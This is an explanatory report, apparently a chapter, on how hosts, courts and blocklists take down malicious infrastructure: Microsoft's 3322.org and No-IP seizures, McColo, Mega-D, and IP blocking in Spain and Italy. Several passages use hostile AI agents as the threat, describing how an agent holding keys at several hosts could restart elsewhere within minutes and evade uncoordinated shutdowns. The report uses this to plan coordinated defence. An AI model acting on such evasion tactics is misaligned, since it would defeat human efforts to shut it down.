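2. If a name was on Microsoft's list, those servers directed the visitor to a sinkhole.
3. If it wasn't, they passed the lookup to 3322.org's own name servers and returned the answer.

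The filter still broke some lawful services. Separate lookups are used to find a machine's address and the server that accepts its mail. In CircleID's *Microsoft’s Takedown of 3322.org* (2012), the antispam specialist Suresh Ramasubramanian wrote that the filter passed on address lookups but returned an error for mail lookups. People who received email under a 3322.org name had to change their email addresses, though he did not say how many.

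Dan Hubbard of OpenDNS, which runs a lookup service, thought 3322.org carried little lawful traffic. He said in Krebs on Security's *Malware Dragnet Snags Millions of Infected PCs* (2012) that OpenDNS had blocked the whole domain for almost two years and rarely received complaints. But most of the lawful users were in China, and probably few of them used OpenDNS.

The attackers lost only part of their network. Joe Stewart, a malware researcher at Dell SecureWorks, found that the takeover had disrupted 57% of the espionage-related subdomains he was tracking. Damballa, a security company, was tracking about 70 botnets controlled through subdomains of 3322.org, and all of them had backup addresses under other domains.

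Microsoft reported blocking 609 million connections from 7.65 million internet addresses in 16 days. Its lawyer Richard Boscovich had earlier told Krebs on Security that more than 35 million addresses had tried to connect within hours of the takeover. The two address figures can't both be right if they count the same thing. The later figure, 7.65 million, is probably more reliable, but one computer can use several addresses, so it isn't a count of computers.

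Microsoft settled with the operator, Peng Yong, about two weeks after announcing the case, and dropped the lawsuit. Peng agreed to run the name servers again, send the listed subdomains to a sinkhole managed by China's computer emergency response team, and block new malicious names as Microsoft or that team found them. Peng had been better placed than Microsoft to do this from the start, since he could disable one name without handling anyone else's lookups. However, Ramasubramanian, who criticised the takeover, conceded that 3322.org had not responded to complaints.

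### Microsoft's takeover of No-IP

In June 2014 Microsoft used the same method against No-IP, a dynamic DNS service run by the US company Vitalwerks. Microsoft was targeting Bladabindi and Jenxcus, malware it had detected 7.4 million times in a year. In *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, Boscovich (2014) accused No-IP of doing too little about abuse despite many reports from security researchers. On June 26, a federal court in Nevada heard only Microsoft's side and gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains.

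No-IP says it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on June 30, when someone knocked on its chief executive's door. Secrecy makes sense if a warning would reach the attackers, but No-IP was not one of them. The company says an email or call to its abuse desk would have been enough to get the malicious names removed.

No-IP's spokeswoman, Natalie Goguen, told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft had listed more than 18,000 malicious names, of which No-IP found only about 2,000 still active. She said four million names had gone offline. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* later put the totals at 22,000 listed names and nearly five million offline, with 1.8 million websites and devices unreachable. Microsoft acknowledged outages for "a number of" customers but gave no total in its settlement statement. No-IP had an interest in making the damage look large, but by its figures,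 Microsoft's list covered only about 0.5% of the names that went offline.

Microsoft attributed the outage to a "technical error". No-IP said Microsoft had misconfigured its name servers, which failed to answer the billions of lookups that No-IP normally received each day. The 3322.org filter had been a poor test for that load. It handled almost 35 million lookups for unlisted names on September 25, 2012, and two billion a day would be nearly 60 times as many.

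The companies also disagree about when service returned. Microsoft said it had restored service by 6 a.m. Pacific time on July 1, according to the Benton Institute's *Microsoft admits to technical error in IP takeover, but No-IP still down*. No-IP says this is false. Microsoft gave back 22 domains on July 2 and the last one on July 3. No-IP says service was normal within 24 hours of each return, once name servers around the world had picked up the change. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that the last users got service back after nearly a week.

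Customers who commented on No-IP's announcement had lost the use of security cameras, servers and a company's telephone system. One used cameras to check on an infirm mother who lived alone. For some, the disruption lasted longer than the outage because they had switched to other names during it and then had to reconfigure machines that were hard to reach.

In the settlement, which the companies announced on July 9, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the attackers. Both sides agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. No-IP's *Update to Microsoft Takedown* says other terms are confidential, so it isn't known whether Microsoft paid anything.

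| | 3322.org, 2012 | No-IP, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains taken over | 1 | 23 |
| Share of names on Microsoft's list | About 2.5% | About 0.5% |
| What failed for lawful users | Email | Websites, cameras and remote access |
| How long Microsoft held the domains | At least 16 days | Two to three days |
| Who blocks the malicious names after the settlement | The operator, with China's response team | The operator, which disables them |

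The SANS Internet Storm Center warned at the time that the same reasoning could justify filtering a large cloud service, because criminals use those too. A hostile agent could easily create this problem. For example, seizing Hugging Face's domain to close the July agents' command channel would have cut off all the site's users. For a shared domain, the request should therefore go first to whoever can delete the offending name, page or file, with a deadline of hours if the harm is urgent. A court order remains useful if the operator refuses.

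### Police seizures of servers

On June 21, 2011, the FBI raided a data centre in Virginia where the Swiss host DigitalOne leased space. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011), DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents wanted one customer's servers but also took dozens belonging to others. DigitalOne's website and those of 120 other companies were still down 35 hours later. Many more businesses may have been affected, because most of DigitalOne's customers were resellers with hundreds or thousands of customers each.

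The bookmarking site Pinboard was one unrelated customer that lost a server. Its *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011) offers a likely explanation for the loss. DigitalOne used blade servers, thin machines that share an enclosure, so an FBI agent who takes one enclosure takes about a dozen servers. Pinboard's server came back after about a day. The site was offline for only several hours because a second server held a full copy of its data, but it ran with reduced features for about four days.

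The FBI apparently took less equipment than people first thought. Marco Arment, who rented a DigitalOne server for his reading app Instapaper, initially believed the FBI had nearly all of the app's data. Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011) quotes his correction: DigitalOne had told him that the agents took one enclosure of 16 servers and left behind the one holding his disks. The FBI did seize a Pinboard server that contained the company's whole database.

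The purpose of the raid is also unclear. The Next Web's *The F.B.I. confiscated an Instapaper server in an unrelated raid* (2011) repeats a New York Times report in which an unnamed source linked the raid to the hacking group LulzSec. MuckRock's *Instapaper raid*, a public records request, links it to a different operation, in which the FBI seized 22 servers in the United States. The FBI doesn't appear to have confirmed either link.

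The same kind of seizure could now affect more people, since each server may run virtual machines for many tenants. A provider can make a seizure less likely by offering investigators a verified copy of the agent's memory and disk, but they may still insist on taking the hardware. Pinboard understood that police routinely remove as much equipment as they need to protect the evidence and stop suspects from covering their tracks.

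In November 2026 police used a less disruptive method against Gootloader, malware that led to ransomware attacks. They removed it from the hacked WordPress websites that spread it, whose owners were also victims. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed it from more than 100 servers. The Dutch police count 681 cleaned websites and 218 seized domains across all the countries involved, in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). Cleaning a site can leave its lawful content online, but it won't keep the attacker out if the original weakness remains, and officials who change software on someone else's server may break something.

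### Disconnecting a host: McColo

A hosting company buys its internet connection from larger networks, called its upstream providers. If they all stop carrying its traffic, everything it hosts becomes unreachable. They can do this without a court order if their contracts allow it.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that customers of McColo, a hosting company in California, ran botnets, fake pharmacies and sites with child sexual abuse images. Complaints to McColo had not worked. After the Washington Post presented evidence of these activities to McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, both disconnected it on November 11, 2008, and six major botnets lost their control servers.

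Spam fell immediately, but estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* estimated that attempted deliveries fell by about 60%. It suggested that the lowest estimates came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Those lists already stopped most botnet mail, so its disappearance barely changed the amount that got through.

Clayton found a similar effect in the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, one of the provider's filters rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they went to addresses that didn't exist. Afterwards, it rejected about 50,000 a day. Spam from blocklisted addresses also fell more than spam overall.

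McColo briefly got back online on November 15 by buying a connection from a reseller of the European carrier Telia, and its botnets began sending spam again. Telia cut the connection within hours. A reseller that hasn't heard about a disconnection can undo it, so networks that disconnect a provider should tell others.

Spam volumes started rising again two weeks after McColo was shut down and had returned to their old level by spring, according to Martin (2009) in *Spam levels recover*. eWeek reported that Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March, while the security company MessageLabs put it in February. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam sent less for a time, but that the total volume had recovered.

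Attackers adapted quickly to later disconnections. Spam fell by 38% in August 2009 when Real Host, a Latvian provider, went offline, but Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that spam returned to normal within days.

Clayton's study doesn't cover McColo's lawful customers, if McColo had any. Spamhaus assumed that the disconnection had interrupted police investigations of McColo's customers, and expected criminals to infect many new computers to replace the ones they could no longer control. If upstream providers disconnected an ordinary cloud company because of one hostile agent, the damage would probably be more like Railway's outage.

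### Hosts that serve criminals and hosts that criminals abuse

*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other US agencies and partners in five other countries, tries to distinguish companies like McColo from ordinary hosts with bad customers. It defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts don't cooperate in good faith with court orders or victims' complaints, and some demand excessive paperwork before they will consider a takedown.

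A legitimate host may not know that criminals are using its servers. CISA says bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints about their customers, increasingly rent or steal capacity from legitimate companies and resell it to criminals. The legitimate company then sees only the reseller's account.

Outsiders can't observe what a host knows, so they must judge it by its conduct. Silence alone is weak evidence of complicity, since many ordinary hosts in the study by Canali and colleagues also ignored genuine complaints. Refusing a valid court order or moving a reported customer to a new address is stronger evidence. A host that removes the reported workload and can show when it did so should normally get the benefit of the doubt. No-IP's case shows the risk of deciding too early, since Microsoft withdrew its suspicion only after seeing evidence it could have requested before suing.

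CISA warns against blocking a host's entire network. A bulletproof host may spread its customers across several networks so that they make up only a small part of each, and blocking a whole network can then cut off lawful traffic. It may also fail to stop the criminals, because a bulletproof host can get a new network identification number in two to five business days and move its addresses to the new network.

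To limit the harm to lawful customers, CISA recommends that internet providers:

- decide case by case whether to filter a single address, a range or a whole network;
- record when and why they added each filter;
- remove addresses from the list once a legitimate company takes them over;
- tell customers about the filters, and consider letting them opt out;
- answer questions from blocked parties promptly and correct mistakes.

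It also suggests blocking malicious ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then asking the network responsible, or its upstream provider, to confirm that the abusive customers are gone. If nobody acts, the block starts again. This gives a negligent host a reason to respond, but a 90-day block could ruin a small company that happens to have an address in the range. A host that can prove it has fixed the problem should be able to end the block sooner.

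For new customers, CISA advises checking identity documents and bank details, for example through a one-cent payment. It also recommends having the customer send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them. This test wouldn't stop an AI agent that can send email, so a provider worried about agents should rely more on the payment and identity checks.

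CISA expects that pressure on bulletproof hosts may push criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints. That should make the criminals easier to remove, but it would also put more of them on the same machines and networks as innocent tenants.

### Why joint action matters

Mega-D, a botnet that at its peak sent about a third of the world's spam, survived several attempts to stop it. In October 2008 US authorities froze its owners' assets. The following month it lost command-and-control servers at McColo. A year later it was again a major source of spam.

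On November 6, 2009, the security company FireEye coordinated dozens of internet providers, domain registrars and nonprofit organisations so that the Mega-D botnet lost its control servers and domain names at the same time. By November 9 its spam had almost stopped. If the participants had acted one at a time, the operators could have used a surviving server to send the infected computers a new list of addresses.

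Joint action is difficult because one missing participant can spoil it. Suppose that an attack depends on n hosts, any one of which is enough to rebuild the others. If each host acts in time with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is

$$p^n$$

If an attack is spread over ten hosts, and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping its part, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. With twenty hosts it is 12%. To raise the chance to 90% with ten hosts, each would have to be about 99% reliable. Getting one unresponsive host to cooperate, or having its upstream provider block the particular server, may therefore help more than making the cooperative hosts slightly faster.

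Even a well-coordinated takedown may not last. Mega-D exceeded its earlier spam levels by November 22, 16 days after FireEye's operation. Its operators were still free and could build new control servers.

A recent operation shows how the methods have changed. Between June 15 and 19, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several national police forces acted against Amadey, which gives attackers access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says different criminals developed the two tools, but investigators who analysed the malware with AI found both used the same infrastructure. Microsoft's lawyers could then treat the two operations as one conspiracy under RICO, a US law against organised crime, and act against both in a single case.

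The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026) reports that court orders, domain seizures, registrations and notices to providers together took the control points offline. Registration probably means claiming unused domain names that the malware would try next. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* counts 326 servers and 142 domains in the wider operation, which also covered other malware. A notice can be the least harmful of these tools, because it lets the host remove one server and leave the others running. Microsoft's announcement doesn't say whether any lawful customers lost service.

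Microsoft said it had cut off criminal control of more than 18,000 victim computers. It had linked the two tools to more than 140,000 infections in the first half of May, so the operation may have missed most of them, although the figures cover different periods. StealC's operators then rebuilt their network. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that in November police dismantled more than 100 of its servers, which they traced to a bulletproof host called Virtualine, but made no arrests. The June operation had therefore disrupted StealC for about five months at most.

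Some botnets have no central control server to seize. In Sality, which had up to a million machines at its peak, infected computers pass instructions directly to one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes how investigators disrupted it on August 31, 2026, by redirecting the infected computers' traffic to sinkholes. Agents that leave each other messages on public services could be similarly hard to stop, because each can keep running after the others are gone.

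An agent may also rebuild much faster than Mega-D's operators did. If it holds keys at five hosts and one shuts it down, it could start a new copy at another within minutes. The hosts would need to agree on a time, save their evidence beforehand and then isolate the agent's workloads together. If the agent is doing serious harm in the meantime, waiting for the slowest host may do more damage than acting separately. The hosts could block its attacks on outside victims immediately and isolate its workloads at the agreed time, though the block might alert the agent.

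### How hosts can reach one another

The companies hosting parts of the July 2026 attack investigated separately, and they could have connected the evidence sooner if they had been in better contact. The most direct way to reach another provider is through the abuse contact in the public record for an internet address, but a message sent there may wait behind ordinary complaints.

Government centres can help when that fails. US companies can contact CISA's operations centre by phone or email at any hour, or their local FBI office. CISA asks for the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment involved and a contact person. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre also monitors its reporting page around the clock. Neither centre can make a foreign host act, but either may know whom to call there.

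Communications companies also exchange warnings through an industry group, the Communications Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members of such groups commonly label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far a recipient may pass them on:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber, strict | The recipient's organisation, where people need to know |
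| Amber | The organisation and its clients, where they need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A host that warns another about a stolen key would usually want to label the warning amber under the Traffic Light Protocol, so that the second host can alert the affected tenant. Red would prevent the second host from telling the tenant, while green might let details of the tenant's weakness spread before anyone had fixed it. The label is a convention without legal force, and privacy rules still apply.

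People stop sharing information if others ignore these limits. After an earlier Microsoft action against the Zeus botnet, a researcher at the security company Fox-IT alleged that the court papers contained details his company had given in confidence to a closed mailing list. According to Ramasubramanian, Microsoft had also seized domains that researchers and police were using to monitor Zeus. Microsoft could have avoided seizing those domains by first checking briefly and privately with the other investigators.

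Most legal reporting duties require a company to report to its government. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud, data-centre and domain-name companies, among others. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. A tenant's attack may count as significant if it causes others considerable damage. In the United States, a 2022 law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for critical infrastructure companies and leaves CISA to define by regulation which companies and incidents it covers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

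None of these laws generally requires a host to warn another host that the same agent is using the other host's machines. Seventy-two hours would also have been too long to wait during the July attack. Contracts could fill part of this gap. CISA suggests that internet providers agree on a code of conduct and make it binding through their traffic-exchange contracts. Hosts could add duties to keep an emergency contact available at all hours and to pass on credible evidence about a shared attacker within an hour or two.

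## Blocking shared IP addresses

If a host doesn't respond, outsiders can block its addresses. An internet provider can stop its subscribers from connecting to an address, and a mail server can refuse messages from it. Either block takes only minutes, but it also affects everyone else who uses the address.

### Why so many sites share one address

An IP address could once host only one encrypted website, because the server had to prove its identity before the visitor's browser sent the site's name. Browsers now send the name at the start of the connection, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so one address can serve many sites. Content delivery networks (CDNs) such as Cloudflare, which pass traffic between websites and their visitors, depend on this.

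Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an IP address to themselves in February 2025. Among the million most popular domains, only 9% did. One Squarespace address served almost 9.8 million domains. One of the four researchers works for Cloudflare and another used to, but these figures come from DNS records, not from Cloudflare's traffic.

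Some of the domains are parked, meaning they have no real website. Even without the addresses that hold only parked domains, 50 addresses serve 48% of all the domains in the study. Sharing is also increasing. In 2015, 80% of domains were on 0.9% of the addresses, and by 2024, 80% were on 0.2%.

When an internet provider blocks an address, it discards the traffic before the browser can send the site's name, so every site on that address fails in the same way. Visitors usually see a connection error with no explanation. The site's owner sees a healthy server and perhaps fewer visitors from one country.

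*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Richter, 2026) found that less than 2% of active addresses produced over 40% of a large CDN's traffic. Blocking one of these addresses on the sender's side affects everyone behind it, as a rate limit does.

### What the blocker has to see

More precise blocks require the blocker to see more of the traffic.

| Block by | What the blocker has to see | What else it blocks | How the target can evade it |
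|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The destination of each packet | Every service on the address | Move to another address |
| Name, during the lookup | Requests to the blocker's own lookup servers | Everything under that name | Use a new name, or have visitors use another lookup service |
| Name, during the connection | The SNI field | Everything under that name | Encrypt the field |
| Page | The full request | Nothing else | Move the content to another page |

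Encryption normally hides the page from everyone except the visitor and the company that runs the server or CDN. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer privacy technology, can also hide the site's name from internet providers. Van der Sar, in *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*, reports that the Spanish football league LaLiga cited it in court as an obstacle to blocking by name. Hiding the name can therefore push blockers back towards blocking by IP address, which harms more bystanders.

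Blocking a domain name can also disrupt many services that depend on it. On October 19, 2024, a copyright holder used Italy's Piracy Shield system to block a Google subdomain that supports Google Drive and YouTube. Both services were down in Italy for several hours. Some users still couldn't reach them the next day because DNS servers had saved the false answer.

### Pennsylvania and Austria

An early legal test came from a 2002 Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to block child sexual abuse images on the state's orders. A judge could issue an order without hearing from the website's owner. Providers mostly blocked IP addresses or domain names because they didn't have the equipment to filter individual pages.

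In *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court found that providers had blocked more than 1.19 million innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. The court struck down the blocking law, mainly because it suppressed so much lawful speech. Nobody disputed that the targeted images were illegal, so even a very strong reason for blocking may not justify an imprecise method.

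In the summer of 2022, Austrian internet providers had to block a list of pirate sites and several Cloudflare IP addresses. Blocking the addresses also cut off access to thousands of unrelated websites. The order already covered the pirate sites' domain names, so the address blocks added protection only against people who could get around the domain blocks.

### The case for fast blocking

Rights holders have good reason to want fast blocking, because a live match loses most of its value when it ends and a court order the following week comes too late. LaLiga says piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, although it has also estimated its annual losses from illegal streaming at around €200 million.

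Address blocking also reaches some targets that name blocking can't. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* summarises a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office. The paper says address blocking may be the only practical option if a host won't cooperate, or if a piracy app connects to a server without using a domain name. A few servers can supply many piracy services, so blocking them can be effective. However, the paper recommends not blocking address ranges known to contain shared hosting, and lifting each block when the live event ends.

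### Spain's matchday blocks

In December 2024, a Barcelona court ordered Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses during football matches if they were linked to pirate streams. LaLiga obtained the order with a broadcasting company owned by Telefónica, one of the providers. The blocks began in February 2025. They mostly followed the EU paper's advice on duration but repeatedly included shared addresses.

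OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks between January and June 2026 using tests that volunteers ran on their own connections. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of connections from a Spanish network failed while almost all those from Germany succeeded. It also counted addresses where one Spanish provider, Digi, answered encrypted connections with a false certificate. OONI then checked which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

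About 554,500 domains, or 6%, used a blocked address at some point. In many one-hour periods, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. The harm depended heavily on how each company assigns its addresses:

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 |

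Amazon gives many customers their own addresses, so a mistaken block there usually affects fewer bystanders. But other companies rely on some Amazon addresses. The affected names included entry points to Amazon's file storage and the registry for Terraform, a tool that companies use to set up servers. An engineer in Spain could have had a server repair fail because of a block imposed during a football match.

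The domain count gives a website that nobody in Spain visits the same weight as a popular one, so it doesn't measure how many people lost something they needed. It also includes the pirate sites and some domains that were still reachable through another address. On the other hand, OONI couldn't detect blocks on addresses its volunteers never tested. Cloudflare paid for part of the research, and LaLiga disputes the method.

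LaLiga's blocking has affected legitimate services, although LaLiga has called it "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services". In November 2026 the blocks hit the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service. Van der Sar reports in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that the forum became unreachable shortly after 22:00 on a Saturday and moved from Cloudflare to Amazon's CDN the next day.

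Opponents have so far failed to stop the blocks. In March 2025, the Barcelona court rejected challenges from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association. That October, a committee of Spain's Congress voted down a non-binding proposal to end address blocking. In June 2026, *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* (Bustos, 2026) said that Congress now wanted to ban the blocks. But in September, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reported that they had resumed with the new season.

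On November 27, 2026, the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal. Van der Sar explains in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that the court found no special constitutional significance in the case and didn't rule on whether the blocks were lawful. Spanish news sites reported that the court had also rejected Cloudflare's appeal. RootedCON says it has no legal options left in Spain, though it may still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights.

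### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's system is faster and has fewer checks. Under a 2023 law, approved rights holders submit an IP address or domain name with evidence of piracy to a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator. Internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check the request first. In February 2024, blocking one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

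AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy in *90th Minute*, which they checked against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider. The copy contained 10,918 addresses that the platform had blocked by June 4, 2025. All but 152 were still blocked, so the typical block had lasted far longer than any match.

The researchers looked for other websites on these addresses and for services that depended on them. They found 7,114 names that were still affected, of which 1,931 answered web requests. They checked each of these sites and confirmed that 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery, and 19 Albanian websites on a single address. Another 617 were streaming sites, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining 804.

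The 510 confirmed sites are a minimum, since the study missed many domains and didn't test services such as email and databases. This figure can't be compared with OONI's 554,500, because OONI didn't check what each domain contained. Spain's blocks affect far more domains at once but usually end soon after the match. In Italy, affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average.

Long blocks also hurt people who get the address later. Companies often lease addresses for a limited time, so after a streamer leaves, an innocent customer can get an address that is still blocked. The researchers found 451 still-blocked addresses that had been leased after the block began. A Portuguese hosting company that had rented a blocked address from the German host Hetzner noticed a problem only when its email to Italian customers stopped working. It asked for a new address and never learned why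 the old one had failed.

A 2024 amendment lets owners ask AGCOM to remove a block, which can take up to five days. They must first discover that the block exists. AGCOM added a page for checking individual addresses in 2025, but it requires a CAPTCHA, so a host can't easily check thousands of addresses. The 2024 amendment also allows blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining what share of use that means.

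It is unclear how much piracy the system prevents. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports that the authorities and many rights holders consider it a success, although estimated losses kept rising. Losses might have risen more without it. But evasion looks easy, since 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could track later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. LaLiga says its own blocks cut piracy in Spain by 40–60%.

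Italy has kept expanding the system despite these problems, adding films and television series in March 2025. By October 2026, the total had passed 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). That is nearly three times as many domain blocks and twice as many address blocks as in the leaked list from June 2025.

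AGCOM also fined Cloudflare €14 million. On July 17, 2026, a court in Lazio upheld the fine and rejected Cloudflare's challenge to the system. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reports that Cloudflare says it will appeal. Cloudflare argues that the system conflicts with EU law and lets private companies block lawful content without oversight or a right of appeal.

### How a host can aim more precisely

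Outsiders imposed all these blocks over content on servers they did not run. A host can usually remove a tenant's site or isolate its machine while leaving the shared address working for everyone else. The figures from Spain and Italy therefore show what may happen if a host leaves the problem to outsiders, not the effects of the host's own measures.

Courts in Paris ordered Cloudflare to block access from France to named sites that were showing pirated sport. Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that Cloudflare blocked those sites on its own CDN but not in its public DNS resolver. The broadcaster Canal+ wanted penalties of €50,000 per site per day, but the court accepted Cloudflare's approach. The case weakens Cloudflare's position elsewhere, because if it can block individual sites for French visitors, it could presumably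 do the same for Spanish ones.

A host can still over-block when it blocks a destination. Suppose a hostile agent sends stolen data to a website behind a Cloudflare address. If the host drops all traffic to that address across its network, none of its tenants can reach the other sites at that address. One of those sites might be the payment service that another tenant's shop depends on. The host should apply the rule only to the agent's machine, and extend it only if other machines start sending data to the same site.

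### How one tenant gets a whole range listed

Unlike court orders, private blocklists are optional for mail server owners. To check a connection from 192.0.2.25, a server can reverse the four numbers, add the list's domain and look up the resulting name, such as 25.2.0.192.list.example. If the name exists, the address is on the list, and the server can reject the message or treat it as more likely to be spam. Some websites and firewalls use similar lists to refuse other connections, so a listing can affect more than email.

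Blocklist operators often start by listing one address that was used to send spam or attack someone. If the abuse continues, they may add the neighbouring addresses and eventually every address the host owns. UCEPROTECT, a blocklist used by some mail servers, publishes three levels that correspond roughly to single addresses, ranges and entire networks.

List operators widen a listing to cover more addresses for two main reasons. Some spammers spread their messages over many addresses, so listing one at a time is too slow. Some hosts ignore complaints, or give a reported customer a new address and let the abuse continue. A wider listing makes other customers complain to the host or leave, which gives the host a financial reason to act.

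Whether a wider listing is reasonable depends on how concentrated the abuse is. The Italian data illustrates this, although it covers pirate streams and not spam. GZ Remittance had 1,035 blocked addresses in just 15 blocks of 256, while the large French host OVH had 719 spread over 494 such blocks. Listing every affected block in full would give these results:

| Host | Addresses listed | Share that had been blocked individually |
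|---|---|---|
| GZ Remittance | 3,840 | 27% |
| OVH | 126,464 | 0.6% |

This would list about 175 other addresses for every target at OVH but fewer than three at GZ Remittance, where some might be the same customer's spare addresses.

Hosts reply that a large provider will always have some abusive customers, so escalating after a fixed number of incidents penalises size more than negligence. They also object that escalation punishes tenants who have no control over their neighbours. A small business may not be able to move its mail quickly, and it has no contract with the list operator. List operators can answer that mail servers have no duty to accept messages from a network that keeps sending abuse. Escalation is easiest to justify when a host has ignored specific, documented complaints, and it makes little sense when the host removes reported tenants within hours.

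AI agents may make such listings more common, especially on sandbox platforms where many tenants share an outgoing address. If one agent scans strangers' servers, the address may end up on a blocklist, and other tenants' software downloads or calls to outside services may then fail. Those tenants will probably suspect their own code first, so the provider should tell every tenant using the address about the listing.

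### Getting off a list

The host first has to stop the abuse, or the address may soon be listed again. It should then look up the reason for the listing and send the blocklist's operator evidence of the fix, such as when it isolated the workload. A tenant often can't do this alone. For its main list of spam sources, for example, Spamhaus deals only with the provider responsible for the address.

Some blocklist entries expire automatically after a period without abuse, while others last until someone asks for removal. Spamhaus removes addresses for free, but UCEPROTECT has offered faster removal for a fee. RFC 6471, a 2012 guideline for blocklist operators, forbids such fees because they can look like extortion. It also says that listings should be temporary, that operators should respond promptly to removal requests, and that they must disclose how broad their listings are.

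Other servers may still reject mail just after the address is removed from the blocklist, because they can keep a saved copy of the old lookup result. In the meantime, the host can send a tenant's urgent mail from a clean address. It should not do this for the tenant that caused the listing, since list operators may treat it as evasion.

Hosts can avoid some blocklist listings by finding abuse before the list operator does. M3AAWG recommends signing up for feedback loops, in which email companies send the host copies of messages that recipients reported as spam. The host can then shut down the hijacked mail account. This works well for spam but not for port scans or stolen logins, which don't arrive as email.

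### Separate addresses and temporary blocks

The most thorough remedy is to stop sharing addresses. M3AAWG recommends giving each customer a separate IPv6 range and each website a separate address. Separate website addresses make it easier for the host to trace abuse and suspend one customer. A hostile agent could switch among the 2^64 addresses in its range, so anyone blocking it needs to block the whole range, which is safe only if no other customer is in it.

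IPv6 can't solve the problem alone because many visitors and services still use IPv4. A website with its own IPv6 address may therefore also need a shared IPv4 address, and blocking that address would cut off anyone who can't use IPv6. Richter found far less large-scale address sharing under IPv6, except among some mobile carriers.

A host could send agents' outgoing IPv4 traffic through addresses that no mail server or ordinary website uses. If 1,000 tenants running agents share four addresses, blocklisting one address affects about 250 of them. With 50 addresses it affects about 20, and with a dedicated address for each tenant it affects only the tenant responsible. However, some websites may block every address they associate with agents, including those of lawful agents.

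A dedicated address can carry its bad reputation to the next tenant. Before reassigning one, the host should check the main blocklists, request removal from any that list it, and test connections from several countries. It could also leave the address unused for a few weeks, though that wouldn't have helped with many of Italy's blocks, which had no end date.

Every block should therefore expire unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. Sommese and colleagues would abandon address blocking for piracy and limit name blocks to the duration of the live event. They believe France received few complaints about its earlier system because its blocks lasted for a fixed time. The French regulator also checked requests before providers acted on them, which may have done as much to limit complaints. France has since passed a law that allows immediate blocking.

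Correcting a mistaken block should take little longer than imposing one. Italy allows 30 minutes to impose a block and up to five days to lift one. Sommese and colleagues recommend notifying the owner immediately and publishing each block as soon as it takes effect, so that outsiders can spot mistakes. For each block, a host could record the reason, the expiry time and a contact who can lift it at any hour. If the address turns out to be shared, that person should be able to lift the block before looking for a narrower one.

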